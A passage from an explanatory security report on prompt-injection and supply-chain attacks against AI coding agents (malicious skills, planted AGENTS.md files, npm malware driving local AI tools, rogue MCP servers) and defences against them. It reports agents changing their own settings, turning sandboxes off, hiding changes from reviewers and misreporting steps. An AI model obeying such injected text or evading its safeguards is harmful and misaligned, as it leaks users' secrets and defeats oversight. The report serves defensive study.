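The difference matters to a defender who watches only the files that the model reads. In the log-viewer example, the agent opens each file with its own tool, so its log shows a series of suspicious reads. In the Paperclip chain, the collector opened the files through the operating system, so the agent's log might contain only the command that downloaded and started the collector, among the other installation steps. The secrets didn't have to enter the model's context, so a filter that searched the model's messages and tool calls for credentials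 could have missed them.

Permission rules can have the same gap. Anthropic says Claude Code enforces these rules in software rather than relying on the model, so a persuasive document can't remove them. But the University of Vermont warns that the agent's file tools and the programs it starts from the command line reach the same files under separate controls. A rule that stops the file reader from opening a private key may not stop a script from opening it.

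Claude Code's operating-system sandbox covers programs that the agent starts, but by default, according to Anthropic's documentation, it lets them read almost the whole computer. A company that turns on the sandbox still has to block access to the places where it keeps secrets, or stop the collector from sending them out.

Like the data thieves that Liu and colleagues identified, this attack used a program to carry out the theft, so the attacker had less persuading to do. The agent only had to run an installer, which coding agents do routinely. A model's refusal rate for direct requests to steal secrets could therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in this attack.

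An agent can also collect the secrets itself, as with the deployment skill that Etteib and colleagues found, so defenders have to watch both the files it reads and the programs it launches.

### What 1.7 million installs means

By August 2, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip family. This total counts each skill separately, so someone who installed six of the skills could add six to it. Zenity Labs notes that several individual skills each showed nearly 300,000 installs, so if people usually installed the main skills together, the total would represent only about 300,000 installations of the set.

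Even that would not be the number of users. skills.sh's *Privacy* page explains that the installation tool sends the directory a message each time it installs a skill. The directory removes duplicates within each hour, using a short fingerprint based partly on the user's internet address, then discards the fingerprint. A person who reinstalls a skill the next day can therefore be counted twice, and an automated system that sets up a fresh computer several times a day can be counted many more times.

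Some of the installs may also have been fake. Vercel found people trying to inflate their install counts within days of the directory's launch. A copy of the genuine Paperclip project's skills.sh page, *paperclipai/paperclip*, from before the campaign showed only 312 installs across nine skills. One of the look-alike's skills already had 2,264 on July 5, three days after the attacker created the repository. When the paperclip-board skill showed 58,400 installs on Claude Code Marketplaces, it had one GitHub star, which users give a project to bookmark it. These figures are suspicious, but nobody has shown that the attacker faked any installs.

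A genuine install didn't necessarily lead to a theft. The agent still had to use the skill, open the setup document and run the collector, and it had no reason to do that if Paperclip was already working. Anyone who installed a skill before July 11 received a clean copy, which would have become dangerous only after an update.

The counter also misses anyone who turned off its reporting, copied the files directly from GitHub, or used the fake Python packages. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know the number of unique victims. That number could be far below 1.7 million, but the install count alone isn't enough for even a rough estimate.

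In a press release, Zenity (2026) also mentions a malicious skill with more than 250,000 installs that went undetected for several months. The Paperclip skills were online for only about four weeks, so that skill appears to be a different case.

### Why PyPI was faster

The malicious setup document stayed online for 22 days. Researchers found the fake Browser Use package on PyPI in less than two hours and the fake Paperclip package within an hour. The packages came from the same attacker and sent stolen credentials to the same address as the skills.

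PyPI (2025) says it processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. Users can report a package directly to PyPI, and security researchers who regularly scan new packages have a faster channel. skills.sh's *Frequently Asked Questions* instead tells users to report a problem with a skill by opening an issue in the skill's GitHub repository, which in this campaign belonged to the attacker.

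Malware can cause harm even when it is caught within hours. After attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package for connecting software to language models, people downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to PyPI (2026). LiteLLM already had many users, whereas the fake packages in the Paperclip campaign were new. Zenity Labs reports that both packages recorded downloads until July 26 but doesn't explain who was still downloading them.

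Vercel had safeguards that should have helped it catch the skills. It says that Claude reviews every text file in a skill's folder and repeats the review when the content changes. The reviewer is supposed to flag hidden code that a skill decodes and runs, a description that fits the setup procedure well. Vercel's system for detecting fake installs also treats a new skill from an unknown repository as suspicious if it suddenly enters the top ten. The Paperclip skills' repository was nine days old when they reached eighth place on the trending list.

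Neither Vercel nor Zenity Labs explains why these checks failed to stop the campaign. The automated reviewer may have judged the document safe or may not have reviewed the changed files. The outside audits might not have helped either, since the skills.sh directory excludes a skill only if it fails all of them.

OSV's July 13 entry listed the attacker's web domain, which the malicious setup document also used. Searching public skills for that domain could have exposed the Paperclip family nearly three weeks before its removal. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills less than 12 hours after Zenity Labs reported them, so most of the delay was in finding the attack.

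Zenity used the discovery to promote AI Total, a free service that runs a skill in an isolated environment with fake credentials and records what happens. The company announced the service on August 6, the same week as a $125 million funding round. In its press release, Zenity argues that reading a skill can miss behaviour that appears only when it runs. The Paperclip case only partly supports this. The collector wasn't in the skill's files, so running the skill was a good way to obtain it, but anyone who opened the setup document could read the plain-text instruction to download and execute it.

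Independent evidence confirms much of the account. Amazon's security scanner and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski both reported the fake Browser Use package, and OSV's entry confirms where it sent the stolen data. The details of the skills, including the dates the attacker changed them, come mainly from Zenity Labs.

Removing the listings didn't delete the skills from users' computers or from other repositories that had copied them, and it couldn't recover stolen credentials. According to OSV's entry for the Browser Use package, the attacker quickly checked whether stolen credentials worked. Hacktron's *paperclip-ai @0.1.1* (2026) reproduces that finding for the fake Paperclip package. A victim who only deleted the skill would have left those credentials usable.

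## Planted instruction files and npm malware that used developers' own agents

The Paperclip attack required somebody to install a skill. In three other cases, attackers found ways to instruct a coding agent without the developer choosing a skill or tool for it. One used an instruction file in a Downloads folder, and the other two used npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, to spread malware that exploited the AI tools on a developer's computer. None of the three is a documented case of the incident-response lure, but the more recent npm attack, SANDWORM_MODE, is the closest known real case of an attacker using MCP tool descriptions to gather secrets.

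### A file in the Downloads folder

AGENTS.md is a plain-text file in which developers tell coding agents how to work on a project, including which tools to use and how to run the tests. OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads it before starting work, and Claude Code has an equivalent called CLAUDE.md. Agents follow the file much as they follow a skill, but it isn't a tool manifest because it describes a project rather than a tool.

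In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack that used one of these files. The company's software for monitoring AI agents had stopped a customer's agent from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The instruction to install it was disguised as ordinary engineering notes in an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Nobody knows who wrote the file or how it got there.

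The company's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then tested two instruction files themselves. Only the first row of this table describes a real attack.

| Case | Author of the file | Pretext | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's computer | Unknown attacker | Engineering guidelines | The agent tried to install the package, and the monitoring software stopped it |
| Codex test | The same attacker | Engineering guidelines | Codex ran the malware or a harmless substitute in more than 90% of attempts |
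| Claude Code test | The researchers | A company's internal gateway | Claude Code exposed a login token in about 50% of attempts |

Forever Security says no malicious code ran on the customer's computer, and there is no known loss. But in the later tests, Codex changed its own settings before installing the package, so the customer's agent may have done the same before the software stopped it.

It's also unclear what the package would have done. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that function-color belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file relied on a macOS feature. The real case is therefore evidence that someone tried to install malware, but not that a secret was stolen.

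The researchers built a web page that saves an AGENTS.md file to the Downloads folder without a click. This is one way the customer's file could have arrived. David reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without asking by default, though they show a notification, while Brave asks first.

The attack requires somebody to start an agent in the Downloads folder, although Forever Security tells security leaders that nobody has to click anything or make a mistake. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people start agents there to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded.

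Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent there, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started from that folder. Neither figure shows how many people are at risk, because a company may count towards the half even if only one employee ever did it, and the 1,300 sessions are hard to interpret without the total number of sessions.

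### Why Codex obeyed

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* explains that Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, but that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. In the test, the testers opened Codex in Downloads and gave it an ordinary task. Before starting the task, Codex changed its settings to add a server that supposedly provided project tools, then installed the package.

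The real package ran only once, in an isolated virtual machine. In most attempts, the researchers replaced it with a harmless program that opens a calculator. The success rate of more than 90% therefore measures how often Codex obeyed the file, not how much damage the malware could do.

The settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, in any project. The attacker also instructed Codex to start a second session with its approval prompts and sandbox switched off. An attacker may not always need to give that second instruction. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) covers another Forever Security experiment, in which Cursor's sandbox blocked a command. Cursor's agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the malicious web page told it to.

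The planted file is 13 kilobytes (roughly 2,000 words), and the harmful section comes near the end. Help Net Security reports that the file's length and mundane tone help the attack, because Codex refuses a short request to install a package. But a short request also lacks the detail that makes an installation look like part of a project's set-up, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the tone alone contributes. The result still fits Leong's finding about casual notes and forged orders, so a fake incident-response procedure written as dull documentation might work better than an alarming one.

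### The false company gateway

To find out whether the problem was limited to Codex, Weizman and Samet wrote a CLAUDE.md file inspired by the attacker's. They found Claude Code much harder to fool, and the version that worked used a different pretext. It asked for a small settings change, supposedly to connect Claude Code to the company's internal gateway. The request could seem routine because some companies do route employees' AI traffic through such a gateway. In the test, the gateway address belonged to a server the researchers controlled.

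Claude Code sends the user's login token with each request to Anthropic's model. After the change, it sent the token to the researchers' server instead. They replayed a captured token to Anthropic's service, which authenticated them as the victim, and took over the account without running any code.

The token left the computer as part of the agent's normal traffic, so the agent never had to search for a secret, open a credentials file or gather anything in one place. A defender who watched only for an agent reading private keys would have missed the theft, because the suspicious step was the change to the address where the agent sent its traffic.

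The attacker could also do more than steal the token. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, the attacker's server could pose as the AI model and send back commands to run with the sandbox off. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers ran code within the same session by getting Claude Code to start a helper agent, which immediately connected through their server.

Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a settings change like this one and often refuses changes that look wrong. The 50% and 90% rates are not a fair comparison of the two products because the researchers asked one agent to redirect its traffic and the other to install a package. Help Net Security does not report the number of attempts or the model versions.

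### Is there anything to patch?

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. But their own results suggest that a different design could help. OpenAI could stop Codex from trusting the Downloads folder just because the user has worked there before. Both companies could also require a person's approval before an agent changes where it sends its traffic or which servers it starts. Brave's prompt shows that a browser can interrupt the attack earlier.

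It's unclear whether either company has replied to the finding. Clubic writes that both companies advise users to start agents in the project's own folder and keep approvals and the sandbox on. Help Net Security attributes very similar advice to the researchers, so Clubic may have misattributed it.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a simulated attack in which its security testers made a malicious code library that detected Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file's instructions, adding a five-minute delay to a program and leaving the change out of its summary for human reviewers. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of any compromised library.

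Anthropic and Microsoft declined a separate Forever Security report about the browsers built into coding tools, because users are asked whether they trust a project folder before they work in it. Weizman told Help Net Security that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic did accept a report that Noma Security filed one day after Forever Security's. OpenAI had not answered Forever Security by late October.

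OpenAI's reply to NVIDIA raises the reasonable objection that an attacker whose malicious library is already running on a developer's computer can often steal secrets without persuading an agent to do anything. The two npm attacks show what such an attacker might still want from an agent.

### The Nx compromise of August 2025

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious npm versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. The next day, Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) described the compromise in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* as one of the first documented attacks of its kind to abuse AI tools. They put Nx's downloads at 4.6 million a week.

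The attackers got in through a flaw in the project's automated workflow, which dated from August 21. According to BeyondMachines, they used a pull request with a specially written title to steal the token for publishing Nx on npm. Snyk estimates that Claude Code generated the August 21 code contribution. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) reports that the malicious versions stayed online for just over five hours. Nx averages about 140,000 downloads in five hours, but that figure includes older, clean versions.

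When someone installed a malicious version, a script ran automatically and searched the computer for secrets. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes how the script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran the tool with permission checks switched off and prompted it to list files that might hold secrets.

The attackers wrote that prompt, but the AI tool received it just as it would a request from the developer. In the usual indirect prompt injection, the tool would have read the instruction in a document or tool description. Here the attackers already had the user's authority, much like the GTG-1002 hackers who posed as security testers, so a false company procedure would have helped them less than it would in a manifest.

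The stolen data first passed through the computer's temporary folder, where Hive Pro lists an inventory file among the traces of the attack. Chou (2025) explains in *s1ngularity* that the malware then uploaded the secrets to a public GitHub repository it created in the victim's own account. Developers use GitHub constantly, so a rule that blocked only unfamiliar destinations would probably have allowed the upload. Orca Security points out that anyone with access to the repositories could see the secrets, so other criminals could have taken them too.

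According to BeyondMachines, the security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 files among the leaked data. A later account, *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), reports 2,180 compromised GitHub accounts and 7,200 exposed repositories. The malware also added shutdown commands to the files that run when a user opens a terminal. A group that Google calls UNC6426 later used GitHub tokens stolen in the compromise.

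The malware's script could steal tokens from a computer with no AI tools on it, so *The s1ngularity npm Attack* goes too far in blaming the developers' own AI assistants for all 2,180 compromised accounts. The totals also don't measure how often Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q obeyed the prompt, because many tokens could have been stolen even if the assistants frequently refused.

An AI tool could judge where to look and recognise a likely secret under an unexpected name, while an ordinary script finds only the files its author anticipated. Okta compares the technique to "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on the computer. Here the malware launched the agent, mainly to search for secrets, unlike in the Paperclip campaign, where the agent launched the collector.

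### SANDWORM_MODE and its rogue MCP server

About six months later, npm malware used a tool manifest to do something similar. The security company Socket found the campaign in February 2026 and named it SANDWORM_MODE. It involved at least 19 packages published under two aliases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*. Many had names similar to those of popular packages, so that a developer might install one by mistake. Field Effect reports that some impersonated Claude Code and the personal agent OpenClaw.

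Other security companies have confirmed the central finding. SafeDep's *npm SANDWORM_MODE Attack*, which analyses samples the company captured before npm removed them, lists the malicious MCP server among their effects. Raj's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026), an analysis for Endor Labs, describes how the malware installed the server and registered it with AI coding assistants.

SecurityWeek reports that the malware first stole credentials and cryptocurrency keys with its own code rather than through the agent. In a second stage, it searched password managers, installed the MCP server and tried to spread to other projects.

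CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* reports that the malware put the server in a hidden folder, under a name that sounded like a developer's utility. The malware then edited the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf to register the server as a trusted provider of tools. Other analyses list slightly different targets, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

The server offered three tools whose names suggested they would index a project, check its code style and scan its dependencies. SC Media reports that the attacker put the malicious instructions in the tools' descriptions. According to CyberInsider, the instructions told agents to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets without informing the user.

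This closely resembles the calculator that Invariant Labs had demonstrated about ten months earlier, including the demand for secrecy. But the SANDWORM_MODE malware registered its own server, so the developer never had to choose the server or approve its description.

The attacker relied on agents trusting the developer's own settings and the names of routine development tasks. Scanning a project's packages is a real security check that gives an agent a good reason to read the project's files, but not the developer's private keys. The secrecy resembles the incident-response lure, but available descriptions of the attack mention no breach, emergency or security team.

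The accounts agree that the agent was supposed to collect secrets but differ on the next step. CyberInsider mentions only collection, while CrowdStrike says the instructions were to read the secrets and exfiltrate them. The server ran on the developer's own computer, so anything an agent passed to it would have arrived there first. The attacker could have used the server for staging and sent the secrets out later, though this is inferred from the design and was not observed. The possibility matters to defenders because a tool call to a local program may look as if the data never left the computer.

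An analysis of the malware's code shows what the attacker wanted agents to do, but not how many followed the instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli's later tests found wide differences between models, so the outcome may have depended heavily on which model the victim used. The malware's own code had already stolen many of the same kinds of secrets, so even a confirmed theft from an infected computer wouldn't prove that an agent had helped.

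The campaign could also spread without an agent. The malware used stolen npm tokens to publish more malicious packages, and it changed Git's settings so that each new or copied project on the computer was infected too. CyberInsider reports that Socket also found a public GitHub Action that posed as a code-quality scanner and stole secrets from automated workflows. npm and GitHub removed the malicious packages and related infrastructure after the researchers reported them.

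OpenAI's objection to NVIDIA's report applies to the first theft in SANDWORM_MODE, which needed no agent, but is less convincing for what could happen afterwards. The malware's first search could find only the secrets on the computer at that moment, while a tool from the server it added to the agent's settings could prompt the agent to collect new ones weeks later. Deleting only the npm package would have left the server in place, because it had its own folder and its own entries in those settings.

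## Policy controls: who may instruct an agent, and how manifests are reviewed

The SANDWORM_MODE server got its authority from a few lines in a settings file. Once a tool is on an agent's list, the agent may follow anything in its description, whoever wrote it. An organisation can limit that trust by ruling that a manifest may describe a tool but may not declare an incident, grant approval or widen the agent's authority.

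The log viewer's author, for example, may tell the agent how to format a date or which parameter takes the name of a job, because nobody knows these things better. But the author has no authority to announce a breach at a customer's company or decide who may read its keys. If the tool's description does either, the agent should treat the text as an unverified report from an outsider, even if it turns out to be true.

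The rule depends on what the text is meant to authorise, not on its tone. An agent that looked only for threats and capital letters would have missed the casual note that some models in Leong's tests followed more often than a forged order. It would also have missed the planted file in the Downloads folder, which read like dull engineering notes.

The Paperclip set-up document is a harder case because a manifest may legitimately explain how to install a tool. The rule covers the document only if the organisation has already decided where agents may install software from, in which case the document amounts to an attempt to widen that permission.

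### Confirming an incident outside the manifest

An agent needs to be able to check whether an incident is real through a channel that the manifest's author can't write to, which security staff call out-of-band verification. For example, the agent could look up the incident in the company's incident system, using an address and login that an administrator has set. Neither the agent nor the user's account should be able to change those settings, because SANDWORM_MODE rewrote the settings of several coding tools and Codex changed its own in the Downloads test.

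The software around the model should check whether a claimed incident is real, because the agents in He and colleagues' tests often had a reliable way to check an impostor's story and didn't use it. A framework could refuse certain actions, such as opening a credential store for an investigation, unless it finds an open incident that covers them. The same kind of check would have exposed the made-up approval number in Sidot's software pipeline, which several reviewers cited without looking it up.

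The agent also needs a procedure to follow once the incident is confirmed. Security teams write these procedures, called runbooks, in advance and can sign them digitally. The team signs the exact text with a private key, and the framework checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes a word, the check fails. The model can't verify a signature just by reading the text, because an attacker can write that the text has a valid one.

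A signature shows who issued a runbook but not whether it applies today, so an attacker could reuse a genuine one from last year's breach. The US National Security Agency (NSA) raises the same problem for messages between agents and tools in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), and recommends expiry times and replay protection. A signed runbook could likewise carry an incident number, an expiry time and a list of the systems it covers.

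Some steps, such as revoking the keys of a live service, should also need a named approver. The policy should list these approvers by role before any incident, and a manifest can't add anyone to the list. Each approval should cover one action and one recipient.

Finally, the agent needs a way to alert the real security team when it refuses an instruction. When attacks failed in MCPTox, the models had usually ignored the planted text without comment, so nobody would have learned that a tool was malicious. The alert should include the suspicious text and the tool's name and version, and it should go through a channel the administrator controls.

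The team should rely on the alert itself, not the agent's claim that it sent one, because some agents in He and colleagues' tests reported steps they hadn't taken. The framework should also suspend the tool as soon as the agent raises an alert, because Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified an injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

### A genuine emergency

Suppose that criminals really have broken into the company that makes the log viewer. An honest employee there adds a warning to the tool's description, advising customers to replace the key that connects the log viewer to their systems. The employee puts it there because this is the fastest way to reach every customer's agent. The rule's downside is greatest in a case like this, because the warning is true and the agent won't act on most of it.

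| Action | On an unconfirmed warning | After the security team confirms the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the log viewer and pause the task | The agent does this at once | The pause lasts until the team lifts it |
| Send the warning to the security team | The agent does this at once | The team keeps the warning as evidence |
| List the credentials the log viewer could reach, by name and owner | The agent waits | The agent follows the signed runbook |
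| Revoke and replace a credential | The agent waits | The agent acts once a named approver agrees |
| Send the value of a secret to an outside party | The agent refuses | The agent still refuses |

The security team calls the log viewer's maker on a number it already has, confirms the breach, opens an incident and issues the runbook. If this takes half an hour, the agent has stopped sending data to the log viewer in the meantime, but an intruder who has the key can keep using it until somebody revokes it.

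A half-hour delay can matter a great deal. During the LiteLLM compromise, people downloaded the malicious versions about 780 times a minute on average, so another half hour would have meant roughly 23,000 more downloads. The attacker in the Paperclip campaign quickly tested whether stolen credentials worked. A policy that ignores the harm from delay will probably not last, because staff will bypass it during the first real breach.

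The company can shorten the delay without letting agents take orders from the manifest. It can keep someone on call to answer agents' alerts, write runbooks for likely breaches in advance, and let agents take a few harmless steps immediately. Unlike sending out a secret, pausing one task is easy to undo if the warning proves false.

Revoking keys falls between the two, because the keys can be replaced but a live service may fail in the meantime. If agents revoked keys whenever a manifest mentioned a breach, an attacker could shut down a company's systems by editing a description. The company might still allow automatic replacement of keys that it can change without an interruption. For other keys, waiting briefly for a human is probably worth the risk.

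If the incident system is offline or under the intruder's control, the fallback is a phone call between people who already have each other's numbers. The agent stays paused until somebody makes that call.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train the rule into the model. Instruction-priority training uses many examples in which instructions from different sources conflict, and rewards the model for following the source with more authority. The operator usually ranks above the user, and both rank above text that arrives through a tool.

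Tool descriptions are hard to place in this order because they may sit in the system prompt, as in MCPTox. A model that ranked text by its position would then give them the operator's authority. Training has to teach the model to use a description only as a guide to calling the tool.

Claude Fable 5.1 rejected the forged permission in Zhang's tests, which is some evidence that models can make this kind of distinction. But a model can also be too suspicious. In *Skill-Inject*, Claude Opus 4.5 dismissed the operator's own security protocol, which would slow the response during a real breach. Signed runbooks would help only if the framework checked the signature and reported the result to the model in a form that outside text couldn't imitate.

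Shaikh and Montaruli propose that MCP label each piece of text as either description or instruction, which it doesn't do now. Labels written by the server's author would be easy to falsify, so they would help only if the client enforced its own limits on each type of text.

They also point out that no model provider's contracts guarantee a level of resistance to injection, and that any model update could change that resistance. Success rates differed so much between models in their tests that a company relying on training alone depends heavily on its choice of model.

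### Human approval

Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions. This works only if the person reads the request and the request contains what they need to judge it.

People who see a long series of harmless prompts tend to stop reading them, which security staff call approval fatigue. A developer who gets 50 prompts a day, of which one in 10,000 is malicious, would see a malicious one about once every 200 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Gal Weizman's remark that everyone just hits "Trust" suggests that this already happens with project folders, although it is one researcher's impression and not a measurement.

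The design of the trust prompts makes the habit worse. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes the prompts that coding tools show when a user opens a project folder, whose settings may start MCP servers. Gemini CLI lists the servers by name, so a careful user can check them. Cursor's command-line tool mentions MCP only in general terms, and GitHub Copilot's doesn't mention it at all. Every tool selects trust by default. When Claude Code runs on an automated build server through Anthropic's official GitHub Action, it shows no prompt.

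A Copilot user who reads every word of that prompt still wouldn't learn that they were approving a server. Reading more carefully can't help when the information is missing, so these prompts need a different remedy from fatigue.

Approving individual tool calls leaves a similar gap. The Agno framework can ask the user to confirm a call before it runs, but Shaikh and Montaruli note that the user then verifies the action and not where it came from. In the log-viewer attack, the user would see a call to a tool they had asked the agent to use. The confirmation prompt wouldn't show that the tool's description contained an instruction to add a bundle of secrets. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, Cursor's confirmation dialog didn't even show the stolen key.

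A more useful prompt would show the recipient, the complete data, and whether the tool's description has changed since somebody last approved it. The framework can determine all of these for certain, but it can't determine which text led the model to make the call, and the model's own explanation may be wrong. Shaikh and Montaruli cite MindGuard, a detector that looks for the influence of poisoned descriptions in a model's internal attention patterns. Its precision is 94% to 99%, meaning that nearly all of its alarms are correct, but it needs access to the model's internals, which API customers don't have.

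Companies can reduce approval fatigue by asking for approval less often. An agent probably doesn't need approval to read an ordinary source file or call a familiar tool in the usual way. It does need approval to send data to a new recipient, use a tool whose manifest has changed, or use any secret. Requests to use secrets could go to a named approver instead of the person waiting for the agent to finish.

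### Allowlists, fixed versions and change alerts

People who review a manifest before installation have time to read it because no task is waiting. The simplest control is an allowlist of publishers whose tools and skills agents may use. A list containing the real Paperclip organisation's exact address would have blocked the look-alike.

Allowlists fail when an attacker takes over an approved publisher's repository, because the name on the list stays the same. *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report by AIR, a company that sells protection for agent add-ons, refers to the takeover of the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents.

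Fixing the version helps with this. The company reviews one version, and its agents keep using it until somebody approves another. To check that the text hasn't changed, the software can store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact content. Even a one-word change produces a different hash.

Shaikh and Montaruli describe how a framework could detect changes to MCP tools. When the framework first receives the list of tools, it stores a hash of each description and input schema. Each time it receives the list again, it compares the hashes and, if one differs, warns the user or rejects the tool. None of the twelve frameworks they tested does this, although the check would take almost no time, since each framework requests the list at most once per session.

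Such alerts are needed because, the NSA warns, a trusted MCP server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without asking for consent again. In one demonstration the NSA cites, a malicious server connected beside a WhatsApp tool showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use, a change that a stored hash would have revealed.

A change alert doesn't show whether the new text is dangerous, so somebody still has to read it. If a company connects dozens of tools that change every week, the alerts will cause the same fatigue as any other prompt. Reviewers should therefore see only what has changed, but the comparison should cover all the text the agent reads, including the parameter descriptions. Comparing only the summaries shown to users would have missed the change in Microsoft's invoice scenario, because the summary stayed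 the same.

Hashes also don't protect against text that was malicious from the start, as it was in Invariant Labs' calculator. A reviewer has to recognise such a manifest as malicious on first reading.

### What scanners and sandboxes catch

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner to test how much automated reading could help. It checked each tool description for patterns typical of instructions, encoded content and unusual length. They ran it on the 95 descriptions from their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public MCP servers.

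The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). The check for instruction patterns made all 20 detections by itself and caused six of the false alarms. The other two checks caught nothing new and added three false alarms, so the scanner would have done better on this test without them.

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that legitimately mentioned another tool, as good documentation often does, for example to recommend it for a different kind of file. The scanner also couldn't catch attacks that arrive in a tool's response, because it reads only descriptions. It uses few enough resources to be worth running, but a tool that passes still needs a review.

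Attackers can also evade static scanners, which examine a skill's files without running them.

Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology took another approach with SkillDetonate, which runs a suspicious skill in a sandbox. The tool monitors the boundary between programs and the operating system, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. A skill that steals credentials has to read sensitive data and send it somewhere, however innocent its text looks. SkillDetonate marks sensitive data when the agent or a program reads it, then follows the marker through files, programs, network connections and the model's context. It also follows instructions that a skill creates only while running.

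SkillDetonate caught 97% of attacks in a synthetic benchmark, where its false-positive rate was about 2%, and 87% of real malicious skills. The result on real skills is a better guide to what a company would face. Following data through the model's context matters especially for a fake incident procedure, in which the agent may read the secrets, summarise them and send them out with its own tools.

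A false-positive rate of 2% would produce far more false alarms for a registry than for a company. Liu and colleagues confirmed about one malicious skill in every 630. If the same proportion and error rates held for a registry of 100,000 skills, SkillDetonate would catch about 138 of 159 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 2,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged skill in 15 would be malicious. A company that wanted to install 50 skills could expect one false alarm. Testing them would take around two hours, at about two and a half minutes per skill.

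SkillDetonate's main weakness is that it can detect only what the agent does during the test. If the agent never follows the malicious instruction, the skill looks clean. A test model that is better at resisting injection could therefore miss more of the malicious skills, which could later reach an agent that runs on a weaker model. For this reason, a company should test skills with the most vulnerable model it uses.

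### AIR's test skill

All of these reviews depend on the agent later running what the reviewer examined. In June 2026, AIR tested what happens when the agent runs something different.

AIR built a skill that offered to create a landing page for a user's brand with Stitch, a Google design tool. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the test from AIR's report of 22 June and public GitHub records. The skill sent the agent to an outside page for installation instructions, as many legitimate skills do, but the page was on a look-alike domain that AIR controlled. The skill itself contained no malicious command, and AIR could change the page at any time after a review.

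AIR got the skill into a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and that AIR then changed the outside page. The new instructions only collected the user's email address. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the skill's GitHub stars and open-source reputation also failed to reveal the problem.

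AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents by its own count, some of them on corporate accounts. In its September report, AIR says it "seized control" of them, but the test showed only that the agents would send an email address, although AIR could have put more harmful instructions on the same page. Hoppe independently confirmed how the skill entered the public repository and found that the file was still there in September.

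A hash of the skill's files would not have changed, because AIR changed only the outside page. A sandbox test at installation would also have found nothing if the page was harmless that day. The Paperclip attacker hid the malicious step in a second document, but that document was part of the package, so a thorough reviewer could have read it.

A company can close this gap by copying any outside instructions into the reviewed package, or by rejecting skills that depend on them. Rejection would rule out many add-ons. SiliconANGLE reports AIR's finding that more than 17,800 public add-ons, with a combined 6.7 million installations, take instructions from outside sources that nobody has verified. Most of their developers may have good reasons. Hoppe points out that linking to current documentation is normal for a new and changing product, and that only the address made this link dangerous.

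### The Plugin4Shell flaw

Plugin4Shell, which AIR disclosed on 17 September 2026, broke the link between review and use at a different point. It affected plugins, which are packages that can contain skills and other add-ons for coding agents. Plugin marketplaces fix the version of a plugin by pinning it. After a review, the marketplace records the identifier of one Git commit, an exact snapshot of the code. The agent is supposed to install only that commit.

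AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the right commit but never checked which one they had received. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that Git lets a branch, a named line of development, have a name that looks exactly like a commit identifier. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use such a name to make the agent install different code and still report a clean installation of the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a related flaw with the same result.

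Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace approved a newer version, the agent would fetch it without any action from the user, so an attacker could replace a plugin the user had installed long before. AIR built working exploits for all four agents as research demonstrations, not attacks on users.

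A short check fixes the flaw. After fetching the code, the agent compares the commit it has with the pinned one and stops if they differ. AIR found the flaw in May and told the companies in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Google is retiring Gemini CLI without a fix and directs its users to a newer agent, Antigravity.

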